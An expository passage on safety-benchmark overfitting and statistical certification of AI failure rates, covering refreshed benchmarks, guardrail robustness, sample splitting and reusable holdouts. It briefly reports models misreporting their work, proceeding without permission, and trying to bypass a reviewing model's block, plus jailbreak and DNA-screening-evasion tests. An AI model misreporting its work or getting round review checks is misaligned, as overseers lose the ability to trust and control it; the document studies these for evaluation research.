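$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}.$$

Training on the test usually lowers the first factor on the right, because more misaligned models learn to pass. But it may raise the second, particularly if the training encourages good behaviour before the model can fake it. In the example, the first factor is 9 and the second is 1/9, which gives even odds. If training on the test made every model pass but raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the odds would be 3 to 2. The developer would be better off, even though passing the test would no longer provide evidence of alignment.

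The response is right about how to build a good model, but a safety claim also needs evidence that the model is good. In the second case, the test can't supply the 60% figure, so the developer would need another way to find out whether it was 60% or 6%. The response also suggests using good tests on experimental models that nobody plans to release, to learn which training ideas work. That is sensible, but the tests then influence which ideas are kept, so passing the same tests later is weaker evidence.

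### New prompts for an old benchmark

If developers had overfitted to a public safety benchmark, their models should do worse on new prompts of the same kind. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) provides this comparison for AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark organised by the risks named in government and company policies. An automated pipeline rewrote all the old prompts and added 21 risk categories to the original 314. One language model wrote the new prompts, using varied personas to make the wording more natural, and a larger model criticised the drafts.

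The researchers tested 14 models on both versions in English, with the same model as judge. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0, so higher scores are safer. The average score was 0.06 lower on the new prompts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both versions, but on the new prompts this was only because their providers' filters blocked every request before it reached the model. Without these two, the average drop is 0.07. The table shows some of the other models.

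| Model | AIR-BENCH 2024 | AIR-BENCH Live | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 |

With 670 English prompts in the new version, Hoeffding's margin for a single score is 0.05. Chance could therefore explain many of the smaller changes, but is unlikely to explain the drops of 0.19 and 0.20. The ranking was also less stable than in most of the accuracy studies. Among the 12 models whose providers did not block everything, Kimi K2 fell from second place to seventh, and the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.69, compared with 0.997 in the study of paraphrased questions described earlier.

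These drops don't show that anyone overfitted to the old prompts. The pipeline was designed to produce more realistic requests, and half of the new prompts also included a known technique for getting round refusals. About 6% of the prompts came from the 21 new categories. Any of these changes could lower the score of a model whose developers had never seen AIR-BENCH 2024.

Meta released Llama 3 8B in April 2024, about three months before AIR-BENCH 2024 appeared, so its developers can't have fitted it to the benchmark. Its score still fell by 0.09, more than the average. This is only one model, and some of its drop may be noise, but it suggests that harder prompts could account for a typical drop without any overfitting. Overfitting could have contributed more to the larger drops for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, though those models may simply be more vulnerable to the new style of prompt.

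### A gap of 57 points

A test of guardrails, separate models that screen requests and block the harmful ones, found a much larger drop. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. The most accurate guardrail overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a gap of 57.2 points. The smallest gap was 6.5 points, for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

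About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless requests that a guardrail should allow, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through would therefore do much better on the public set, even if it had never seen either set. Young's totals for harmful and harmless prompts allow an estimate of accuracy on the harmful prompts alone, but only as a range, because they don't show how each guardrail did on the 10 new harmless prompts.

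| Guardrail | All prompts, public → new | Harmful prompts only, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% → 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 83–84% → 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% → 19–27% |

For LlamaGuard-3-8B, the different mixture explains nearly the whole 26-point gap. This guardrail blocked only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public set and the new one. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the mixture explains almost nothing, and the gap on harmful prompts is still more than 50 points.

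That remaining gap could come from overfitting, but the new prompts were also harder by design. The harmful requests in the public benchmarks were mostly explicit, while many of the new ones presented a harmful aim as ordinary business or research. Young acknowledges choosing attack styles that seemed likely to succeed, and lists contamination, overfitting to the style of public prompts, a change in the type of prompt and real differences in ability as possible explanations for the gap. No guardrail in the comparison classified more than 51% of the new prompts correctly. This is still a serious concern for anyone who relies on these guardrails, because real attackers also disguise their requests. The result shows that a guardrail can score high on public benchmarks and still protect poorly, but not that reuse of the public prompts caused the difference.

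### An experiment that would separate the causes

In both comparisons, as in the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the drop in score combines inflation, a change in the prompts and sampling error. To isolate the inflation, researchers could write one large collection of private prompts and split it at random, as Kaggle does, into halves A and B. They would do this before development starts, let developers use only A, and score the final model on both halves. A difference larger than chance would explain would have to come from the use of A.

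The researchers would have to split the collection by prompt family, keeping all paraphrases of a prompt in the same half. Otherwise a model that had learned to refuse one version in half A would also refuse its paraphrase in half B, and comparing the two halves would understate the overfitting.

They could also cancel any accidental difference in difficulty by using two teams. Team 1 develops its model with A and team 2 with B. If $\hat R_A^{(1)}$ is the failure rate of team 1's final model on A, and so on, the estimated inflation is

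$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\hat R_B^{(1)}-\hat R_A^{(1)}\big)+\big(\hat R_A^{(2)}-\hat R_B^{(2)}\big)\Big].$$

If B is harder than A by the same amount for both models, the first difference is too large by that amount and the second is too small by it, so the errors cancel when the two are added. With more teams, the researchers could also vary the feedback. Some teams would see only an overall score, some would read the prompts that their models failed, and some would get no results until the end. This would show how much each kind of feedback adds.

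The main obstacle is the number of prompts. Suppose one team's model truly fails on 2% of requests, and reuse has lowered its measured rate to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 2,300 independent prompts in each half. With 500 in each half, they would miss the difference about three times in four.

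## What does a final test on fresh prompts certify?

The split into halves A and B would measure inflation, but a developer who only wants a valid claim doesn't need that measurement. The developer can select a model on A, freeze it and test it once on B. This procedure, called *sample splitting*, restores the bound for a single model, however many candidates the developer considered beforehand.

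### Why the earlier candidates no longer matter

Let $S$ be everything that shaped the released model $\hat f$: the training data, the selection prompts, every score and every decision. Let $T$ be the $n$ prompts of the final test, independent of $S$. Suppose the developer certifies a failure rate of at most $p$ if the model passes all $n$ prompts.

1. Fix any value of $S$. The model is now a particular model, and the final prompts are still $n$ independent draws from the distribution.
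2. If its true risk is above $p$, it passes them all with probability at most $(1-p)^n$. If its true risk is $p$ or less, certifying it is no mistake.
3. The chance of a wrong certificate is therefore at most $(1-p)^n$ for every value of $S$, and so it is at most $(1-p)^n$ on average.

The bound from a final test on fresh prompts does not depend on the number of candidates. Suppose a team has seen 200 exact scores on its 500 prompts, which left it with an upper bound of 92% on the failure rate. If its chosen model then passes all of 500 fresh prompts, the bound is 0.6%.

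The tester may write the final prompts before development starts, provided nobody consults them during development. Drawing them after the system is frozen prevents leaks, but the tester must draw them from the same distribution and not aim them at the model's known weak points. The system prompt, filters and grader must be frozen along with the weights, because changing any of them can change the true risk.

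### How many prompts the test needs

To certify a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, the tester needs $0.999^n\le0.05$, so

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}=2{,}994.2.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails on less than 0.1% of requests takes 2,995 prompts without a failure, or 3,000 by the rule of three. A test this strict rejects many good models. A model that fails on only 0.01% of requests, a tenth of that limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the test.

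The tester can instead allow $c$ failures and choose $n$ so that a model at the 0.1% limit passes at most 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}\,0.001^i\,0.999^{\,n-i}\le0.05.$$

| Failures allowed | Prompts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% | 39% |

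A test that allows one failure needs 58% more prompts to certify the same thing as a test that allows none. The extra prompts only reduce the risk of rejecting a good model.

The tester has to choose the row before the test. Suppose a tester plans for no failures in 2,995 prompts, sees one, and adds another 1,747 prompts to reach the second row. A model at the 0.1% limit passes the first stage 5.0% of the time. It fails exactly once in the first stage and then passes the second 2.6% of the time, so it passes 7.6% of the time overall.

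These sizes also assume independent prompts. If the prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the correction from the first section would raise 2,995 prompts to roughly 5,700.

### Dividing a fixed supply

Every prompt the developer keeps for the final test is one fewer for choosing the model. With a fixed list of 200 candidates, the developer could avoid the split and apply the union bound to the whole supply, but certifying a failure rate of at most 0.1% would then take 8,290 prompts without a failure. With a split, 2,995 final prompts without a failure are enough, so the split needs no more prompts in total as long as selection uses at most 5,295. If the developer builds models in response to scores, the union bound over the list doesn't apply.

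How many prompts to use for selection depends on the candidates' failure rates. Suppose one in ten candidates has a true failure rate of 0.01% of requests and the rest have a rate of 0.5%, and the developer picks at random from those with no failures on the selection prompts. If the candidates' results are independent, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the chosen model is one of the safer ones.

| Total supply | For selection | For the final test | Failures allowed | Chance of choosing a safer model | Chance of choosing one and certifying it |
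|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,005 | 2,995 | 0 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 5,000 | 258 | 4,742 | 1 | 28% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 3,005 | 2,995 | 0 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 6,000 | 1,258 | 4,742 | 1 | 98% | 90% |

In this example, about 1,250 selection prompts are enough to separate the two types of model, and any further prompts are more useful in the final test. With a supply of 5,000, the larger test leaves too few prompts for selection, so the developer usually picks a bad model to test. A poor split wastes effort but never weakens the certificate, because a bad model would almost certainly fail the final test.

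If developers bring two finalists to the final test and release whichever passes, they are selecting again, which raises the number of prompts required from 2,995 to 3,688.

### When the model fails and a successor takes the test

A developer whose model fails will usually build another. Suppose the tester draws 2,995 fresh prompts each time, and each new model is still just bad enough to pass 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of 20 such models gets through is

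$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64.$$

Each test is valid on its own, with at most a 5% chance of error, but the developer runs a series of tests and stops at the first success.

To limit the error over the whole series, the tester can treat 5% as a budget and spend part of it on each attempt. If attempt $t$ gets a share $\delta_t$, the proof above shows that an unsafe model passes that attempt with probability at most $\delta_t$, whatever happened in the earlier ones. By the union bound, the chance of ever certifying an unsafe model is at most the sum of the shares. The shares used earlier for retries on one test set work here too:

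$$\delta_t=\frac{0.05}{t(t+1)}=0.05\left(\frac1t-\frac1{t+1}\right).$$

Adding them up cancels everything except the first and last terms, so the total after $t$ attempts is $0.05\,(1-\frac1{t+1})$, which never reaches 5%. The third attempt gets $0.05/12$, or about 0.42%, and needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(0.05/12)}{\ln0.999}=\frac{5.481}{0.0010005}\approx5{,}478$$

prompts without a failure.

| Attempt | Share of the error budget | Fresh prompts needed, with no failure |
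|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3,688 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 4,786 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 5,478 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 7,693 |
| 20 | 0.012% | 9,032 |

Allowing for repeat attempts adds 693 prompts to the first attempt, and the number required then grows slowly with each further attempt. A developer who sets a limit of 20 attempts could instead divide the allowed error probability equally among them and use 5,989 prompts each time. This takes more prompts for the first three attempts, the same number for the fourth, and fewer from the fifth on.

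The main drawback is that each attempt uses up its prompts, so three attempts take 13,952 prompts in all. But because the next test will be new, the developers may read everything in a failed test and train on it, which they couldn't do when retrying on one fixed set.

It isn't obvious where a series of tests begins. A company that releases a model every two months could treat each release as a separate claim and allow a 5% chance of error for each, accepting that in the worst case about one certificate in twenty might be wrong. But when a model fails and a replacement is tested for the same release, both tests belong to one series, and readers need to know that the replacement passed after an earlier model failed.

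### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was a failed candidate of this kind. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

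Jain's remarks identify the two areas but no tests, pass marks or numbers of prompts. OpenAI's published cards do list tests in both areas. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the model released in early September, includes "Respecting Auto-Review", which checks whether a model tries to bypass a second model that has blocked its command, and "Broken Search Tool", which checks whether it reports that it couldn't search. Both names also appear in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October card for two related models. That card and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also list a test named "Blocker Deception".

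Tests with the same name don't necessarily use the same prompts. On September 22, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. We therefore can't tell from the names whether GPT-6.2 Astra faced prompts that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, or how many other candidates OpenAI tested in between.

OpenAI built the auto-review test after GPT-6 Astra had finished training, so the test's contents can't have influenced that model. Astra made no attempt to get round the block, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 5% of runs. For any model OpenAI trained later, the test's date alone doesn't guarantee that it is fresh, but it would still be fresh if nobody had used its prompts or results in building that model.

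*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This comparison is with the model released in September, not the shelved one. OpenAI also adjusted what GPT-6.2 Astra refuses after seeing that its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) had declined.

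SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) publicly documents one retest on the same benchmark. SecureBio, an outside group that assesses biological risks, had access to the model from October 26. One of its benchmarks contains requests for an agent to evade the screening that companies apply to synthetic DNA orders. An early variant, with the separate biological filters off, refused 2.1% of these requests. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The updated variant refused 100% with the filters still off. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused 100% throughout.

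A rise from 2.1% to 100% can't be luck, so the winner's curse isn't the concern. But the second result is not a final test on fresh prompts, because OpenAI supplied the new variant after learning how the old one had done on this benchmark. The fix might cover all screening-evasion requests or mainly those resembling the benchmark's. A general fix is more plausible because earlier pre-release models had also refused every request, and testing the variant on new requests would check this directly. SecureBio also describes the variants as one underlying model with different safeguard settings, so certifying the weights alone would have missed the whole difference between them.

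None of these published results is a certificate in the sense used here. If a developer wanted one for a successor and counted the shelved model as the first attempt, certifying a failure rate of at most 0.1% would take 4,786 fresh prompts without a failure.

### Where fresh prompts come from

A hidden set is one source of fresh prompts. MLCommons, an industry consortium, launched its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024 with 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 hidden ones for official tests. Developers can tune on the public prompts as much as they like. If the hidden prompts come from the same process as the public ones, they measure the same true risk, as Kaggle's private scores do, and a low score can't be due to a harder batch.

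However, repeated testing uses up a hidden set of prompts. A pool of 12,000 independent prompts would cover two attempts by one developer at the 0.1% standard, which need 3,688 and 4,786 unused prompts, but not a third. Other developers could be tested on the same prompts, provided no information passed between the companies. The prompts are also hard to keep secret once testing begins, because a tester who queries a model on the developer's servers sends the prompts to the developer. Scoring several models on the same hidden prompts uses fewer prompts but brings back the problem of feedback.

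New prompts avoid this shortage, but the tester must show that they come from the right distribution, which was the difficulty with AIR-BENCH Live. The bound from a generated test holds for the distribution of prompts the generator produces, which may be narrower or harder than the old benchmark. A tester can get two comparable sets by splitting one generated batch at random, as with halves A and B.

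Fresh wording may not be enough if the developer has trained on the same generator's output. The model may have learned patterns specific to that generator, in which case its low failure rate is accurate for that generator's prompts but doesn't apply to other attackers. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI therefore took half the prompts from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data. Its attackers had been instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were certain to do badly. The new model's failure rate is a fair estimate for such prompts, but its lead over the older models is partly a result of how the prompts were produced. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing, which can reveal that an old fault has returned but can't bound the failure rate on new attacks.

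Fresh items drawn from events after the old benchmark appeared are scarce. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI feared contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Twenty items can reveal a great deal about ability, but a safety test of 20 independent prompts with no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

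## Can one test set be reused safely if it reveals less?

A final test on fresh prompts can use up thousands of prompts per attempt. A developer who can't replace them that quickly can leave one hidden set with an evaluator, who limits what each test reveals. This should help because less detailed results leave fewer possible feedback histories. For a final model with no failures in 500 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate was 92% after 200 rounds of exact scores but 25% after 200 rounds of pass or fail. Researchers have designed several procedures that reveal little but still give developers useful feedback.

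### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* for machine-learning competitions. For failure rates, it works like this:

1. The evaluator chooses a step size $\eta$, such as one percentage point, and publishes the first model's score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$.
2. For each later model, the evaluator computes the score privately and compares it with the last published one.
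3. If the new score is lower by more than $\eta$, the evaluator rounds it and publishes it.
4. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old score, and the developers learn only that the new model was not clearly better.

The guarantee covers the best true failure rate so far, not the score of every model. To see how accurate the published score is, suppose the developers submit $k$ models and the test has $n$ prompts. Each new score is at least one step below the last, so there can be at most about $1/\eta$ of them. A feedback history is therefore just a short list of rounds and scores, and the logarithm of the number of histories is at most of order $\ln(k/\eta)/\eta$. Putting this count into Hoeffding's inequality and adding the step itself gives a total error of order

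$$\eta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\eta)}{\eta\,n}}.$$

A smaller step makes the published score finer but allows more histories. The best step size gives an error of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. The number of models, $k$, appears only inside a logarithm, whereas with exact scores the worst-case error grows like $\sqrt k$. However, halving the error takes about eight times as many prompts, compared with four times for a fixed list of models.

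The constants in the proof are too large for its guarantee to be useful on a small benchmark. With 200 models and 500 prompts, the proof bounds the error at about 43 points with 95% confidence, even with the best step size. With 10,000 prompts, the bound is about 15 points.

Counting the possible models directly gives a tighter bound when the final model has no failures. Suppose the step is one percentage point and the developers commit in advance to making no claim if the first score is above 20%. The published score then has 21 possible values and can only fall, so at most $\binom{220}{21}\approx10^{29}$ models could have arisen over 200 rounds. If the evaluator finds that the last model passes all 500 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 13%, which is far below 92% but still too high for most safety claims.

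### Why ordinary leaderboards may hold up

The Ladder weakens the majority-vote attack because very few random models beat the best previous score. Among 200 equally good models submitted in random order, we would expect only about six to do so, and fewer still by a clear margin. The attacker can combine only those few, instead of the hundred or so that score above average.

Blum and Hardt tested this with 4,000 hidden labels and an attack adapted to the Ladder. The attack kept only the submissions that lowered the best score. Ordinary scores became strongly biased, but the Ladder's final score was no further from the truth than the luckiest random submission's score would be.

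They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder changed only a few positions among the top ten, and the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Because this competition had shown little overfitting, the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already reliable. It doesn't test whether the Ladder would have prevented overfitting where it was severe.

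The Ladder may also explain why the inflation that researchers have measured in practice is small. If people use a test set only to check whether their latest model is well ahead of the previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder themselves, even if the leaderboard publishes every score to five decimal places. This explanation is plausible for a competition with one score, but less so for a safety team that reads each failure and writes training data to fix it.

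A fixed step works badly when failure rates are near zero. With a step of one point, once the published failure rate is 1%, even a model with no failures can't change it. Blum and Hardt therefore used a version without a fixed step in their experiments. It publishes a score when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models. They describe this rule as mainly heuristic, because later models depend on the test data and the rule doesn't correct for repeated tests. The rule also relies on a normal approximation, which they justify by assuming that losses are well away from zero, but a good refusal model's loss is close to zero.

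The guarantee also assumes that each developer has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a participant with $M$ accounts raises the number of samples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ to about $M/\varepsilon^3$, up to logarithms. Five teams in one company, each with its own Ladder on the same prompts and able to share results, would be equivalent to one participant with five accounts.

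### Why noise limits overfitting

Another approach is to blur the answers. *Differential privacy*, a definition that computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database, makes this precise. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\gamma$-differentially private if, for any two test sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one prompt and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$P(M(S)\in O)\le e^{\gamma}\,P(M(S')\in O).$$

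When $\gamma$ is small, nobody can tell from the output whether a particular prompt was in the test set. This is a probabilistic version of the swap test, which checks whether the developers would have built the same model if one test prompt had been different. If the developers see only private answers, any model $f$ they build is also private, because further processing can't restore information that the answers left out.

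1. Replace test prompt $X_i$ with a fresh one and let the developers repeat their work. By the definition, the chance that their model fails on $X_i$ changes by at most a factor of $e^\gamma$.
2. In the repeated version, $X_i$ played no part in building the model. The model therefore fails on it as often, on average, as on any new prompt.
3. Averaging over all $n$ prompts gives
$$\mathbb E[R(f)]\le e^{\gamma}\,\mathbb E[\hat R_n(f)].$$

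With $\gamma=0.1$, an average measured failure rate of 2% means an average true rate of at most about 2.2%. The inequality limits the gap between the two rates as a proportion of the score, which is useful when failure rates are low. But it holds only on average over test sets, and a safety claim needs a bound that holds with high probability.

Dwork and colleagues show that if the whole interaction with the test set is $\tau$-differentially private, the final model's score understates its true risk by $\tau$ or more with probability at most $3e^{-\tau^2n}$. For 500 prompts and 95% confidence, this gives a margin of 9.0 points, compared with 5.5 points for a model fixed in advance.

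The usual way to make a score private is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak. Changing one of 500 prompts moves the score by at most 0.2 points. If the noise averages 5 points in size, one answer has $\gamma=0.2/5=0.04$. These values add up over successive answers, so two answers give 0.08 and a third would exceed the 0.09 that the nine-point margin allows. With 10,000 prompts, the evaluator could give 45 answers with the same noise and margin. In a more refined calculation, the total for many answers grows roughly with the square root of their number, but a small benchmark still needs a lot of noise or allows few answers.

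### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' procedure, *Thresholdout*, uses an open set that developers can study freely and a hidden set that only the evaluator sees. It makes the hidden set safer to reuse by giving detailed answers about it only when a model's scores on the two sets differ substantially.

1. The developers submit a model. The evaluator computes its score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the evaluator has added noise, the evaluator returns the open set's score. The developers learn only that this score is about right.
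3. If the difference is larger, the evaluator returns the hidden set's score with fresh noise and deducts one from a budget of $B$ corrections.
4. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

Confirmations use up almost no privacy, so only corrections count against the budget. For $m$ questions, an error of $\tau$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, the hidden set needs a size of order

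$$\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{\tau^2}\sqrt B,$$

apart from a further slowly growing factor. The number of questions can therefore be exponential in the number of prompts, and the number of corrections can grow with its square.

The constants are a problem here too. For 200 questions, an error of 10 points and a budget of one correction, the theorem requires about 1.5 million hidden prompts. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones, so this figure overstates how many prompts are really needed, but a set of 500 is still far too small for the theorem to apply.

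They illustrated the method on the coin-toss data described earlier, where a worthless classifier scored more than 63% accuracy on an ordinary holdout set. When the analyst consulted the holdout set only through Thresholdout, this overfitting disappeared. The experiment's design follows a 1983 simulation by the statistician David Freedman, who picked out the variables that looked significant in pure noise, ran a regression on them with the same data, and found apparently significant relationships. The holdout set had 10,000 examples, too few for the theorem to guarantee anything about an analysis with 10,000 attributes. The result suggests that adding noise can work in practice, but the experiment covers only one way of analysing artificial data and doesn't replace the guarantee.

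A second procedure in the same paper, *SparseValidate*, needs no noise. The evaluator answers yes-or-no questions about the hidden set, such as whether a model's failure rate is below 2%, and stops after a fixed number of "no" answers. A history of almost all "yes" answers takes few bits to describe. With 200 questions and at most five "no" answers, the process could produce about $8.5\times10^{10}$ models, and a final model with no failures in 500 has an upper bound of 5.5% instead of 25%.

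Noise can also improve the Ladder. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added it to both the comparison with the previous best score and the published score. This reduced the error from order $n^{-1/3}$ to order $n^{-2/5}$, ignoring logarithms, so halving the error takes between five and six times as many prompts instead of eight. Hardt also proved that no procedure can beat $n^{-1/3}$ if its published scores stay close to the plain ones. He demonstrated an attack that badly biases the original Ladder but not the noisy version.

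### When many models can be the best

The Ladder protects a reused test set because few models can set a record. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can fail when a benchmark has several criteria and users may weight them differently.

Suppose a refusal benchmark covers weapons and fraud, and developers submit three models in turn.

| Model | Failure rate on weapons | Failure rate on fraud | Average |
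|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If only the average counts, B improves on A and C reveals nothing new. If users may choose the weights, C is also the best model for someone who cares only about fraud, so its score is revealed too, and each additional way of being best can reveal another model's score.

Allouah and Duchi asked how large a test set must be to track the best score so far under every weighting of several criteria, at a fixed accuracy. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size needs to grow only like $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of models submitted, but it grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Once there are some constant times $\ln k$ criteria, the required size is of order $\sqrt k$, the same order needed to answer a different adaptive question about every model. Publishing only the name of the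 leading model does not avoid this growth.

These are worst-case growth rates with unspecified constants. For 200 models, $\ln k$ is 5.3 and $\sqrt k$ is 14, so the change matters little by itself. For a million models, which an automated search could produce, they are 14 and 1,000.

### The attack on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi ran the router attack described earlier to see whether the problem arises on real data. The attacker saw either an overall score, whenever it set a new record, or a router's task scores, whenever no earlier submission had matched or beaten that router on every task. The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best score on held-out data. The table shows the gap that one trial in ten exceeded. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the reused data but not on the held-out data.

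| Benchmark | Score gap, overall records only | Score gap, task scores | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |
| Average | 4.1 points | 8.4 points | 49% | 95% |

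No final router ranked first on held-out data in any trial, so every apparent win was false. The columns differ because of how much the attacker could see. On HELM Capabilities, about 1,000 random routers passed the filter on task scores, while about two set an overall record.

Even the restricted overall scores produced false winners about half the time, possibly because the attack counted any new record, however small, whereas the Ladder requires a minimum improvement. Requiring an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities cut the rate of false winners to 8% with overall scores but only to 67% with task scores. Higher thresholds reduced both rates further but also excluded real improvements.

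Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often this problem arises in ordinary development, so the result mainly weakens the argument that a benchmark with many scores can be trusted because leaderboards with one score have a good record.

This matters for safety because safety suites often report many categories. The updated AIR-BENCH has 335, and developers also weigh refusals of harmful requests against refusals of harmless ones. If developers compare models on one category at a time, with a step of $\eta$, the number of models that can successively become the best is at most

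$$1+d\left\lfloor\frac1\eta\right\rfloor,$$

where $d$ is the number of categories. With a step of 5 points, that is 21 models for one overall score and 401 for 20 categories. A limit of 401 is no restriction at all on a developer who tests 200 snapshots. This is still the milder case. When users can mix the categories freely, the number can grow exponentially with $d$.

An evaluator could fix one weighting in advance and publish only that score, but a reader who cares mostly about biological weapons couldn't tell which model is safest in that respect. Allouah and Duchi propose a compromise, the *Frontier Ladder*, which publishes a model's category scores, with noise, only when the model clearly improves the best result under some permitted weighting. It keeps the guarantee for every weighting, but it still needs more data when there are many categories.

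### Returning only the decision

AI systems that improve themselves reuse test sets faster than people do. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that proposes changes to a system, tests them on a fixed set, and keeps those that seem to help. They call adopting a change that brings no real improvement a "false promotion" and name three causes: picking the best candidate within a round, testing repeatedly over many rounds, and basing later candidates on earlier results.

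Standard corrections for multiple tests deal with the first two. The REUSE procedure also handles adaptive dependence by showing the agent only which candidate was promoted, if any. This resembles the one-bit feedback that Bertran and colleagues gave their research agents, but REUSE also tests whether each improvement is real.

For each candidate, REUSE counts wins, where the candidate succeeds on a task and the current system fails, and losses, where the reverse happens. If the candidate is no better than the current system, each of these tasks has at most a 50% chance of being a win. REUSE promotes the candidate only if so many wins would be very unlikely under that assumption.

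How unlikely depends on the error budget. Suppose there are $K$ candidates per round and the system has accepted $p$ promotions before round $t$. Those promotions could have happened in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ sets of rounds, with $K$ possible winners each time, so there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. For a total error of 5%, each candidate's comparison gets a share of

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{0.05}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

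The shares for all rounds, histories and candidates add up to at most 5%. So with at least 95% probability, every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the distribution the test set was drawn from. This requires that the test set was independent of the starting system and the agent's other data, and that nothing about the test set was revealed except the decisions.

The evidence needed for promotion increases quickly. REUSE allocates half of each share to the promotion test and half to a lower bound for the size of the improvement. With eight candidates per round, a candidate with no losses needs at least 11 wins in the first round and at least 48 in round 50, after three promotions.

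This is a serious limitation for safety. If the current model fails on only 10 of 500 refusal prompts, no successor can win on more than 10, so REUSE would reject even a perfect one. Testing only one candidate, chosen with other data, lowers the first-round requirement to eight wins, but later rounds would soon require more wins than are possible.

### What REUSE achieved

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset about forest plots from which a classifier predicts the type of tree cover. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated each search 30 times. They judged promotions on 50,000 held-out examples. The table gives results for a test set of 2,000 examples. "Overstatement" is the amount by which the test set exaggerated the final improvement.

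| Rule for promotion | False promotions | Final improvement | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if better than the current system | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Same rule, starting from one of the four best so far | 89 of 429 | 6.72 points | 0.47 points |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.45 points | 0.31 points |
| Error divided equally among all 1,600 comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
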